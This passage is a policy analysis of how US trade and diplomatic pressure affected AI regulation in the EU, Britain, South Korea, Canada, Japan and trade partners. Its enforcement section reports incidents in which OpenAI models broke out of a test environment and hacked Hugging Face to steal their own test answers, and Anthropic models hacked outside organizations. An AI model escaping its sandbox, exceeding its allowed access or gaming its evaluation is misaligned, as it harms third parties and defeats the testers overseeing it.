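Tengku Zafrul Aziz, Malaysia's trade minister when it signed in October 2025, defended the agreement, saying it left the country free to make its own policy. The general clauses partly support this claim. Malaysia must consult Washington about certain digital trade deals but doesn't need its consent, and under a footnote to the non-discrimination clause, Malaysia "has the right to regulate in the public interest."

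Rudnitzki and colleagues report that the footnote is missing from the version on the White House website. It is probably genuine, since both CCIA and the trade law post print it as part of the agreement. No other partner has such a footnote, but it doesn't establish that the public interest overrides the promise it is attached to, and according to the trade law post, it may not be worth much.

The official view fits the specific promises poorly. Malaysia agreed to stop requiring American social media and cloud companies to pay 6% of their Malaysian revenue into a domestic fund. It also agreed to repeal or permanently suspend an order to route all domain name lookups, which turn web addresses into numerical ones, through local servers. Both promises leave little room for interpretation. Bangladesh made a similar promise to remove rules that force companies to give the authorities their encryption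 keys. Many privacy advocates would welcome that change, so removing a rule under American pressure doesn't always harm the public.

American negotiators were evidently able to name specific rules they wanted removed. CCIA's survey has headings for platform rules, data storage, news payments, encryption and source code, but none for AI regulation. Few of the ten partners had a binding AI law that the negotiators could have named.

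### Industry's account and the critics' account

CCIA presents the clauses as protection against abuse. It says the source code clause keeps regulators from using licenses and certificates to extract trade secrets or force companies to adopt local technology, and that the tax clause still permits digital taxes that treat everyone alike. CCIA also hopes the agreements will become a template for later negotiations.

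Critics also see a template, and object to it for that reason. Jamila Venturini of Derechos Digitales, a Latin American digital rights group, told Rudnitzki and colleagues that fear of a trade penalty produces "widespread legislative self-censorship", even in countries that have signed no agreement. In *The Digital Trade Data Heist*, Rangel, Vipra and Wallach (2026) studied three older models for trade rules on data. They found that the model in the North American trade agreement limits governments most and has the weakest exceptions. They also found that such rules could hinder efforts to hold AI companies accountable.

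Asked whether the agreements were linked to delayed regulation, CCIA's Jonathan McHale said the relationship "varies significantly across jurisdictions" and isn't always direct. In Indonesia, for example, the delay began well before the trade talks. The president missed a 2024 deadline to set up a data protection authority and still had not set one up in April 2026. In January 2025, nine months before it signed its agreement, Malaysia exempted Amazon, Microsoft and Google from parts of its cybersecurity law, including the duty to report incidents. A local activist fears that the non-discrimination clause will now extend that exemption to other American companies, which would entrench a concession Malaysia had already made on its own.

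The critics have a stronger case about future rules. A small country's legal advisers can't promise ministers that an AI testing law would be safe from challenge under these clauses, and the ministers know who would judge it. That doubt may be enough to stop a draft, even though the number of new digital rules had barely fallen by late 2025.

### When the AI is inside a product

The clauses on technical standards may matter for AI as much as the digital clauses. Malaysia, Indonesia, Cambodia, Argentina, Jordan and several others promise to admit, without further testing, American goods that meet American or international standards. If the United States doesn't require an independent test for a product, the partner country must also "facilitate the acceptance" of whatever procedure American law uses instead.

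Malaysia might want an independent laboratory to check that a household robot controlled by an AI model is safe around children. If American law accepts the manufacturer's own assurance, the manufacturer could argue that Malaysia has to accept it too. The result would resemble the settlement of the European meat hygiene dispute.

CCIA considers these clauses particularly relevant to AI-enabled technologies because they can spare companies repeated tests. However, the clauses apply to goods, so they cover robots, cars and medical devices but probably not a model that people use over the internet.

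### The Technology Prosperity Deals

The United States signed memorandums called Technology Prosperity Deals with Britain in September 2025 and with Japan and South Korea in October. They cover AI, quantum computing and other advanced technologies. All three commit the governments to "pro-innovation AI policy frameworks", a phrase the texts don't define. A government could fairly call almost any AI law pro-innovation, even one with safety tests, if it thought people would adopt AI faster once they trusted it.

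The deals also set new aims for cooperation between the countries' AI institutes. In April 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes agreed to develop common methods for testing advanced models and to run at least one joint test. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Under the 2025 deal, the two institutes' shared mission is to promote secure AI innovation. They are to work on measurement methods and standards, exchange staff and study what the most advanced models can do. The Japanese and South Korean deals set similar goals for those countries' institutes.

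Studying capabilities can include looking for dangerous ones, so the institutes could continue much of their earlier work under the new wording. But the wording did change the purpose officials can cite when they ask for money or staff. It is hard to show that foreign pressure caused the change, at least for Britain. Britain had renamed its institute seven months before the deal and had shelved its planned AI bill, so it gave up little by accepting the phrase.

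None of the three deals imposes legal duties or penalties, but the United States can still withhold the benefits. The British memorandum was to take effect alongside progress on the wider trade deal, and the United States paused it in December 2025. Press reports attributed the pause to American frustration over other British rules, including the digital services tax and food standards. Britain kept the tax despite the pause.

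### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

Pax Silica, the American-led group for cooperation on AI supply chains, held its first summit on December 12, 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert. Its American organizers soon linked it to regulation. When India joined in February 2026, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg said both countries were affirming a "pro-innovation approach" to AI, according to News On AIR's *US Secretary Jacob Helberg Calls Pax Silica Declaration Blueprint for Future Innovation* (2026).

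In June, nearly three dozen countries signed a separate declaration on AI policy that favored growth over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Pax Silica itself had only 24 members that week, according to *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times.

The EU signed the original Pax Silica supply chain declaration on June 25. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents the signing as a way to strengthen chip supplies and create business opportunities. The Commission confirmed that the declaration was not legally binding, but France still objected, reportedly calling the initiative an attempt to "colonize Europe".

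In November the United States proposed turning Pax Silica into a broader economic security pact. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported that EU countries objected to vague definitions, to the American term for AI and to the risk to their freedom to regulate. A Chinese summary of the European coverage, 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), gives more detail on each:

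- The draft's terms "sensitive technologies" and "critical infrastructure" were so broad that Washington might use them to press allies into new technology restrictions. Some governments asked for objective criteria.
- The Trump administration wanted the text to use "Super Intelligence", its official name for AI. The Commission asked for an explanation that the EU understood this as artificial intelligence, the term its own AI Act defines.
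- Washington had long criticized European AI regulation and hoped to use Pax Silica to promote lighter rules.

Ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration on November 15: Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. The EU did not sign because its member states had authorized the Commission to negotiate only four days earlier and had not yet agreed among themselves. The Financial Times expected the Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden to sign that week.

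The declaration includes the footnote the Europeans wanted, which explains that for some participants "Super Intelligence" means artificial intelligence. The definitions stayed broad. Sensitive technologies include software, materials, know-how and production processes, and critical infrastructure includes energy, transport and digital platforms, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). The declaration creates no trade restrictions or treaty-like obligations. It also leaves open how the governments will carry out their commitments, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026).

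Fears for European regulation therefore stem more from the meetings that will follow than from the text. One of the five working groups will cover policies that promote innovation, which gives American officials a regular place to raise foreign AI laws. They can't compel the other governments to do anything, but many of those governments depend on American chips.

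## Did American pressure weaken the EU AI Act?

American pressure probably didn't weaken the Act by much. In July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems by 12 to 16 months. The US government had asked for a pause, but so had many European companies, and the technical standards those rules rely on were late. American officials had criticized the rules for the most powerful models in more detail, but the EU kept those rules and began enforcing them in August. It also banned AI apps that undress people in photos.

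### What the Act requires and who enforces it

The AI Act became law in August 2024 and applies to any company whose AI systems or models reach users in the EU. It bans a few uses of AI, sets strict rules for others, and has separate rules for general-purpose models, which developers build into many products.

| Part of the Act | What it covers | Main duties | Main enforcer | Maximum fine, as a share of worldwide revenue |
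|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibitions | Social scoring and a few other uses | Not to sell or use such systems | National authorities | 7% |
| High-risk systems | AI used in areas such as hiring, education and policing, or as a safety part in products such as medical devices | Manage risks, check data, allow human oversight, assess the system before sale | National authorities | 3% |
| Transparency | Chatbots and AI-generated media | Tell people they are dealing with AI, and mark its output | National authorities | 3% |
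| General-purpose models | Broadly capable models, such as those behind ChatGPT | Document the model, summarize its training data, respect copyright | AI Office | 3% |
| General-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations | Also test for severe risks and reduce them, secure the model, report serious incidents | AI Office | 3% |

The AI Office is part of the European Commission. The systemic risks it polices include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*). The high-risk rules mostly protect individuals, such as job applicants whom a biased system would reject. Postponing these rules leaves those people less protected but changes little about the dangers from the most powerful models.

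### The liability proposal and the code of practice

The EU had already dropped another proposed AI law before it took up changes to the AI Act. In September 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people sue over harm from AI. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presume that a company's breach of duty had caused the harm. On February 11, 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The same day, Vice President JD Vance spoke at an AI summit in Paris. He warned that "excessive regulation" could cripple the industry, as Nolan (2025) recalls in *EU considers weakening landmark AI Act amid pressure from Trump*.

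The Commission had written its plans for this withdrawal before Vance spoke, so his speech did not cause it, although the timing looks suspicious. There is also no public record of an American official asking for the withdrawal. Member states had made little progress on the proposal in more than two years, and European industry disliked it too. The proposal therefore counts as dropped before adoption, most likely for domestic reasons. Axel Voss, the German lawmaker who had led Parliament's work on it, has since accused the Commission of neglecting AI liability, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety rules. Other members of Parliament have proposed adding liability provisions to fill gaps in the Act.

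The US government intervened openly over the code of practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary document that explains how a company can meet its duties under the Act. A company that doesn't sign must show compliance another way and may face closer scrutiny. *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models* (Bertuzzi and Whitford, 2025) reports that in April 2025 the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission and several European governments to argue against adopting the draft as it stood. The Star's *US pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* (2025) cites a person familiar with the letter who said the US Mission also asked the EU to pause the Act's entire phased introduction unless the EU dealt with the American objections.

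The Commission refused, and Agence Europe's *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice* reported the refusal within days. The Commission published the code on July 10, ten weeks after the original deadline. The duties on general-purpose models began to apply on August 2, 2025, as planned. The letter may have contributed to the code's delay, but the drafters also had to deal with complaints from publishers and technology companies.

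It is harder to tell whether the letter changed the code's wording. Google wrote in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that the final version came closer to supporting European innovation than the early drafts. Corporate Europe Observatory, which tracks lobbying in Brussels, blamed the companies for watering down the code (Kroet 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). Lawmakers who had helped shape the Act were already worried about this in March, a month before the letter (Fortune 2025). An AI Office official said in May that American companies did not seem to have changed their attitude to the code under Trump (Kroet 2025, *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official*). The companies negotiated over the text throughout, so they probably influenced it more than one late letter did. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the code, while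 Meta refused.

### How the EU postponed the high-risk rules

The Commission began collecting evidence on how to simplify its digital laws in September 2025. In early November the Financial Times obtained a draft that would give companies a one-year grace period under the high-risk rules and delay fines for breaking the transparency rules until August 2027. A senior EU official told the paper that Brussels had been "engaging" with the Trump administration on adjustments to the Act (*EU set to water down landmark AI Act*, 2025, carried by The Irish Times).

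On November 19 the Commission published its proposal, the Digital Omnibus on AI, as part of a wider package. It would have started the high-risk rules once the necessary standards were ready, and by December 2027 or August 2028 at the latest. Parliament and the member states' governments made those two dates the fixed start dates. They reached a deal on May 7, 2026, and the new law entered into force on July 27, six days before the first high-risk rules would have applied. To finish in time, lawmakers separated the AI changes from the rest of the package, which also covers data protection and is still under negotiation, according to the law firm White & Case's summary, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

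| Duty | Old start date | New start date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and policing | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 | Delayed 16 months |
| High-risk AI in products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 | Delayed 12 months |
| Machine-readable marks on AI output, for systems already on the market | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 | Delayed 4 months |
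| Machine-readable marks, for new systems | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged | Held |
| Duties on general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged | Held |
| AI Office's power to enforce those duties | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged | Held |
| Ban on nudification apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material | None | December 2, 2026 | Tightened |

The delay will have lasting effects, because the Act largely exempts high-risk systems that are on the market before the rules start. The Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), confirms that a company can keep selling new units of the same model without extra obligations as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Suppose a company launches a program for screening job applicants in November 2027. Under the old dates, the program would have had to comply from its first day, but now it can stay on sale indefinitely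 in its original form. Software makers usually update their products, so many will eventually lose the exemption. Still, the delay gives companies 16 more months to launch exempt systems.

The Omnibus also narrowed some duties permanently. AI that only assists users or improves a product's performance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger people or property. Machinery moves out of the Act's main high-risk rules, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law by August 2028. Companies must now support their staff's understanding of AI instead of ensuring that it is sufficient.

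Other changes went the opposite way. The AI Office gained sole authority over AI systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models, and over AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. Most companies in both groups are American. Lawmakers also restored a duty the Commission had wanted to drop. According to White & Case's *EU agrees Digital Omnibus deal to simplify AI rules*, companies must still enter a system in a public EU register even if they consider it exempt from the high-risk rules.

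Parliament and the governments added the nudification ban to the Commission's proposal after Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, produced sexualized images of real people in the winter of 2025–26. The ban covers apps designed to make such images. It also prohibits companies from selling a general image generator if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it and the company lacks reasonable safeguards, such as filters or training the system to refuse. This new safety duty applies to American companies, which is evidence against the claim that the law gave way to American pressure.

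### Standards, competitiveness, lobbying or Washington?

The Omnibus attributes its delays to late preparation. The European standards bodies missed their April 2025 deadline for the standards that explain in practical terms how a company can show, for instance, that a hiring system is accurate enough. Many member states were also late in setting up the authorities that would check compliance. These stated reasons are weak evidence on their own, because a law's preamble is unlikely to mention foreign pressure. But the pattern of delays supports them, since the long delays apply to the duties that depend on standards and assessment bodies, while the rules for general-purpose AI, which have a code of practice, kept their dates.

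The Commission was partly responsible for that unreadiness. The Act lets it write substitute specifications when standards are late. The Act also required it to publish guidelines by February 2026 on which systems count as high-risk, but these were still in draft when the Omnibus appeared in July, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. The Commission might have moved faster if it had badly wanted to keep the 2026 date.

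European worries about competitiveness, rather than American pressure, help to explain why the AI Act was weakened. In September 2024, before Trump's election, a report by the former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi warned that regulation was holding back European technology companies. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked for a two-year pause. Semafor's *EU mulls AI Act pullback to catch up in AI race* (2025) describes objections from industries including banking and energy. It also cites a trade group's survey in which nearly 60% of small European technology companies said regulation had delayed them. These complaints also explain changes that missing standards can't, such as the one for machinery, a major European industry.

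American companies also lobbied for a delay. Meta and Alphabet warned that the Act defined high-risk AI too broadly, and a Reuters headline linked the November proposal to Big Tech's resistance (Mukherjee and Meijer 2025, *EU*). But American model makers got little relief from the duties written specifically for them. If they had been the main force behind the Omnibus, the general-purpose rules would probably have changed more.

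The same is true of the US government. The delay passes the first test of cause, because the Mission's letter came seven months before the Commission's proposal. It passes the second only in part, because the US government had asked for a halt to the whole Act and had complained chiefly about the code for general-purpose models, which went ahead. On the third test, domestic causes explain the delay better, since they fit both its timing and which duties the Commission proposed to delay.

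American pressure may still have contributed. European officials feared in 2025 that Trump might cut off intelligence or weapons for Ukraine, The Irish Times reported, and that fear helped bring them to a trade deal. "Engaging" with Washington could mean anything from explaining the plans to negotiating over them. In the bargaining condition, V was small for the August 2026 start date because neither companies nor authorities were ready for it. Even mild pressure from Washington, Munich or Stockholm could therefore have tipped the decision. Without American pressure, the EU would very likely have postponed the high-risk rules anyway, though perhaps for a shorter time.

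### What Washington asked for and what it got

| American demand or complaint | Date | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid "excessive regulation" of AI | February 2025 | Too vague to judge |
| Don't adopt the code of practice in its draft form | April 2025 | Adopted in July 2025, after revisions |
| Put the whole Act on hold until the EU deals with American objections | April 2025 | Partly granted, for the high-risk rules |
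| Roll back technology rules in return for lower steel tariffs | November 2025 | Refused |
| The Act is a trade barrier | 2025 and 2026 | The Act remains in force, with changes |

The last row refers to USTR's annual report on trade barriers. The 2026 edition lists the AI Act, as the previous one did, according to *Trump’s Updated “Special Book* (St. Louis, 2026), an article by the director of Public Citizen's trade campaign. The 2026 edition also criticizes AI policies in five other jurisdictions, but mostly for favoring local companies, for example through Japanese subsidies. ICLE, an American think tank skeptical of regulation, had asked for several European measures to be listed in the 2026 edition, but that request can't explain the AI Act's entry, which was already in the previous one.

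The Commission never publicly proposed raising the 10²⁵ threshold, removing the extra duties on the most powerful models or lowering the maximum fines. The Omnibus did remove the Commission's power to give codes of practice general legal force across the EU. This loosens the rules only slightly, because the Act still binds companies that don't sign a code.

This list may be incomplete, because the Mission's letter was confidential and negotiators could have made other requests in trade talks. But any private demand that the EU granted would have changed the law, and the final text contains no major change that only Washington wanted.

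### Enforcement since August 2026

Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information about general-purpose models, test them, restrict access to them, and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can also interview employees during an investigation, and it has opened a channel for whistleblowers.

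The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Makers of the most powerful models received additional questions about their safety duties. The requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026). Trump had promised tariffs over the Google fine exactly a month earlier, so the threat did not stop the AI Office from questioning American companies. But the requests commit the EU to little, as The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes them as a preliminary step before any formal investigation.

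The AI Office had more to ask about after two incidents that summer. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The models were trying to steal the hidden answers to their own test, according to The Next Web. On July 31, Anthropic said its models had hacked three other organizations during testing.

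The Commission's language became sharper. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said on September 11 that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). In October its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, disclosed that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use their models. The office had found that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of a Euronews article.

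*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked both companies for more information in November. It wanted to know how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor. The Commission was still gathering information in late November and appears not to have fined anyone under these rules.

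A fine over the summer's incidents may be hard to defend in court. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing, and Constantin (2026) notes in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers dispute the Act's reach. The Act generally exempts testing that a company does before it releases a model. But one of the two OpenAI models was the company's flagship, Sol. If Sol was already on sale in Europe, the AI Office could argue that the duties to manage its risks and keep it secure also applied during the test. The exemption was in the original law, so the Omnibus did not create this gap.

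Critics think the AI Office is too slow and too small. Voss said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. Virkkunen told Parliament that the office has more than 140 employees, of whom just over 40 work in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). That is little more than one safety specialist for each company the office has questioned. The Commission announced 38 additional staff in July, but the New York Times still put the safety unit at about 40 people in late September, so the new staff may have joined other units or not yet arrived.

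The complaint about staffing is stronger than the one about speed. The AI Office had held its powers for only four months by early December, whereas Apple and Meta waited 13 months for decisions under the Digital Markets Act. But the office has so few specialists that it has to rely heavily on what companies tell it. No American official set the staffing level, since the EU decides its own budget, and the Omnibus directs the Commission to give the office enough permanent staff with technical expertise.

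Foreign pressure might matter more for what the EU does next. According to the New York Times report, as summarized by Uuk, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and her colleagues were undecided about regulating AI more strictly because doing so could hurt the EU economically and geopolitically if other countries don't follow. That could become an example of the chilling effect, though European governments would worry about losing business to less regulated countries even if the United States had never made any threats.

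Governments gave the Omnibus final approval on June 29, 2026, according to the law firm CMS (2026), before OpenAI or Anthropic had disclosed any incidents. Lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules before the incidents could raise V, so their vote is weak evidence of whether they would weaken the rules for powerful models now.

### ITIF's objection and the case for full enforcement

In *The EU AI Act’s Costs to American Innovation*, an article for the think tank ITIF, Nagrath (2026) argues that the Act puts most of its burden on American companies and helps China catch up. American chatbots receive more than 95% of Europe's chatbot traffic, and Chinese ones receive 0.03%. Of the 12 developers that have probably trained a model above the 10²⁵ threshold, seven are American and one is European.

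Nagrath also objects to basing fines on worldwide revenue. Microsoft's revenue was $281.7 billion in its 2025 fiscal year, while its AI business was bringing in about $13 billion a year. The maximum fine for general-purpose models, 3% of worldwide revenue, would be about $8.5 billion, or almost two-thirds of that AI revenue. The 7% maximum for prohibited uses would be $19.7 billion, which is more than the AI business was bringing in each year.

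These figures are the maximum fines rather than the likely ones. Fines under the Digital Markets Act have been a small fraction of the maximum. A fine based only on AI revenue would deter a large company less, since it could treat the penalty as a minor expense. A dangerous model can also do far more harm than its revenue would suggest. As for China, the remaining four developers above the threshold are neither American nor European, and the same rules apply to them if they offer their models in the EU. They pay less for compliance mainly because they sell less there.

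But Nagrath is right that the costs fall mainly on American companies. USTR could use that in a Section 301 case, as it did against digital services taxes.

An open letter to the European Council, the body of EU heads of government, makes the opposite case. Three AI policy groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, wrote it, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. According to Uuk's summary, they argue that the danger grew sharply in 2026, as models led by Anthropic's Mythos became able to carry out serious cyberattacks and AI systems attacked European computers. They want the Commission to follow its questions with model evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

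The signatories' most practical point is that the EU should be able to check what companies declare about themselves. The strictest duties depend on these declarations, including how much computing power companies used and how their models performed in safety tests. A company that understates its computing power could avoid the systemic-risk rules. Checking such claims would take many more specialists than the AI Office has.

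They also argue that full enforcement would benefit European companies. That may well be true, since probably only one of those companies has built a model above the threshold, but Washington can quote the argument in its discrimination complaint. The EU can defend the rules more easily by pointing to the summer's incidents, and by asking Chinese and European developers the same questions, as it began to do in August.

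## What happened to AI safety plans outside the EU?

No foreign government is publicly known to have threatened Britain, South Korea, Canada or Japan over a planned AI safety law. Even so, only South Korea has passed a law with fines, and it has delayed them until at least 2027. Britain never published its promised law on the most powerful models, Canada's bill lapsed, and Japan chose a law without fines. Domestic causes explain most of this, but in December 2026 a British minister argued against a law because the country might lose access to American models.

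### Britain's promised law

In July 2024 Britain's new Labour government promised to place legal requirements on the developers of the most powerful AI models. Until then the companies had made only voluntary commitments. Ministers expected to publish a bill by the end of that year. In February 2025 The Guardian reported, citing Labour sources, that ministers had delayed the bill to align with the Trump administration. In June the newspaper reported a further delay of at least a year because ministers wanted a broader bill that also dealt with copyright.

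The cause of the delay to Britain's AI bill cannot be determined. There is no record of an American demand about the bill, and ministers had missed their first target before Trump took office. They also wanted AI companies to invest in Britain and were losing votes in the House of Lords over AI and copyright.

The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on February 14, 2025, three days after Vice President JD Vance's speech in Paris. The technology secretary said the institute would not focus on bias or free speech, subjects on which American conservatives distrusted AI regulators. But nobody has produced evidence that the United States requested the change, and it did not rename its own institute until four months later. The British institute continued to test models for dangerous capabilities, so its work changed less than the new name suggested.

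### When Washington held back the models

The UK AI Security Institute sees companies' models before release only if they agree to share them. On September 9, 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model. Two weeks later, it emerged that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. An official quoted in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners.

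Britain spent the next few weeks lobbying. On October 11 The Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day, in the statement *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Britain's AI minister, Narayan, told Parliament about talks with the companies and the US government to keep the institute's access. Narayan also said that the institute was now testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

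Britain had no AI law, so the American request can't have been a penalty for one. But it showed ministers that Washington could interrupt their supply of something they couldn't replace. In the bargaining condition, this raised both the likely harm from a dispute (C) and the chance of suffering it (p).

On December 6 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a new law on the most advanced AI. He told the BBC it would be a problem if Britain took a legal step and "lost access to the frontier models". He also opposed making independent testing before release a legal duty, according to *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026). Officials reportedly feared that a new regulator could cost the institute its early access to American models. In the same BBC interview, Reynolds said it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks disappear,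 according to the Press Association report *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026).

This is the clearest example so far of a chilling effect, because a minister gave the fear of losing access to the models as the reason. It still isn't proof, because Reynolds didn't say whether he expected the companies or the White House to withhold the models, and only a White House decision would be pressure from another state. The government had also put off its bill for two years, so it may have found the argument convenient.

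Less than three weeks earlier, a committee of MPs had reached the opposite conclusion. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in British AI safety policy, including the lack of any legal power to obtain models, demand incident reports or stop a release. The MPs argue that voluntary cooperation guarantees none of these.

The institute lost access in September without any law to provoke it, which supports the MPs on one point. But a law might not have restored that access, because Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to organizations in the United States. Britain can set conditions for selling a model to British customers, but those conditions give it little influence over a company that isn't selling there.

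*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), an article critical of those powers, cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Smith blames regulatory friction. But Britain has no AI law like the EU's, so its 7% must have other causes, such as data protection rules or companies' own priorities. If those causes matter about as much in the EU, the AI Act and the EU's platform laws together account for delays or withholding in about 4% of releases. A British law with a similar effect would be an inconvenience, though an order from Washington could do far more damage.

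The government has meanwhile sought some powers over AI companies through a different bill, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. In September, Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security. On October 19, the government tabled an AI amendment to the bill, leaving details to later regulations and consultation, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

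As Smith reads it, the amendment would let the government inspect AI developers anywhere in the world, make them test their models and punish those that refuse. It could cover a developer if, for example, a British energy company relied on its model. Narayan had described a more modest aim of finding out about near misses and learning from AI incidents. The amendment may give Britain binding powers over American developers through a cyber security law, even as ministers reject an AI law. Using those powers would test whether Reynolds was right about access.

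### South Korea's law began without fines

South Korea's parliament passed the AI Basic Act almost unanimously in December 2024, and it took effect on January 22, 2026, as planned. Companies must label AI-generated content and manage the risks of "high-impact" systems, such as those used in health care or lending. Large foreign providers must appoint a representative in the country. Makers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's threshold, have extra safety duties, but officials acknowledged when the law took effect that no model yet met the conditions for them.

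South Korea's government promised not to impose fines under its AI law for at least the first year. American trade associations had objected to the law's vague definitions and to the requirement to appoint a representative. South Korea's trade text with the United States doesn't mention the law, but it forbids discrimination against American digital services, and Washington could use that wording to challenge the law.

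Local unreadiness explains the grace period better than American complaints do. In a survey by Startup Alliance, a Korean industry group, 98% of AI startups said they were not ready to comply. The grace period helps them as much as it helps Google or OpenAI, and the law kept the duty to appoint a representative, which mattered most to foreign companies. The American complaints came before the grace period and so could have caused it, but it matches them only in part.

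Washington also had little to object to, because the maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. Microsoft's theoretical maximum under the EU's general-purpose AI rules is about $8.5 billion, more than 400,000 times as much. A fine that small may draw less foreign opposition, but it gives a large company almost no financial reason to comply.

### Canada's lapsed bill and Japan's mild law

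Canada proposed its AI and Data Act in June 2022, before ChatGPT was released. It would have made companies assess and reduce the risks of high-impact systems, with fines of up to 5% of worldwide revenue for the worst offenses. A parliamentary committee was still working on it when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and suspended Parliament on January 6, 2025. The suspension ended the bill, along with all other unfinished government bills.

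American pressure almost certainly didn't end Canada's AI bill. American companies had criticized it, but so had Canadian academics and civil society groups, who complained that it left nearly every important definition to later regulations. Trudeau resigned because he had lost his party's support, and although Trump had already threatened Canada with tariffs, those threats were over migration and drugs.

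It is harder to say why Canada's next government didn't bring the bill back. The country still had a voluntary code for generative AI from 2023 and a safety institute, founded in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. In June 2025 Canada's first AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he would put less weight on regulation, and pointed out that neither the United States nor China wanted to be constrained. That same month Canada gave up its digital services tax to restart trade talks with the United States. A new AI law with large fines for American companies would have been awkward then, whether or not US officials had raised the issue.

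Japan's ruling party discussed a stricter law in early 2024, with reporting duties and penalties for the developers of the most powerful models. The AI Promotion Act that parliament passed in May 2025 has neither. Under the act, companies should cooperate with the government, which can investigate harmful uses of AI and give guidance. The government wanted Japan to become the easiest country in which to develop and use AI, and its advisers had already recommended a light approach in 2024, before Trump returned to office. Because the law has no penalties to remove, foreign governments have little reason to attack it.

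### The American order and the accord that followed

The United States revoked its main AI safety measure without any foreign pressure. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 based its reporting requirements on the Defense Production Act. The Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports in September 2024 but never finalized it. The Republican Party had promised in its election platform to repeal the order, and Trump did so on January 20, 2025, less than 15 months after Biden issued it.

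The Trump administration later partly reversed its position. On September 29, 2026, it signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with leading AI companies. Ten days later, its AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models, which The Straits Times took as a sign that Trump's opposition to binding requirements was shifting. On December 3, according to Reuters, the White House said six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

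The summer's hacking incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic probably did more to bring about this change than diplomacy did, and no rival government forced it. The accord shares some measures with the British MPs' list, including outside checks on companies' claims, but it is not backed by a statute. The accord itself sets no fine for a company that misses the December deadline, and a later president could drop it as easily as Trump dropped Biden's order.

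### Do elections end more commitments than foreign threats?

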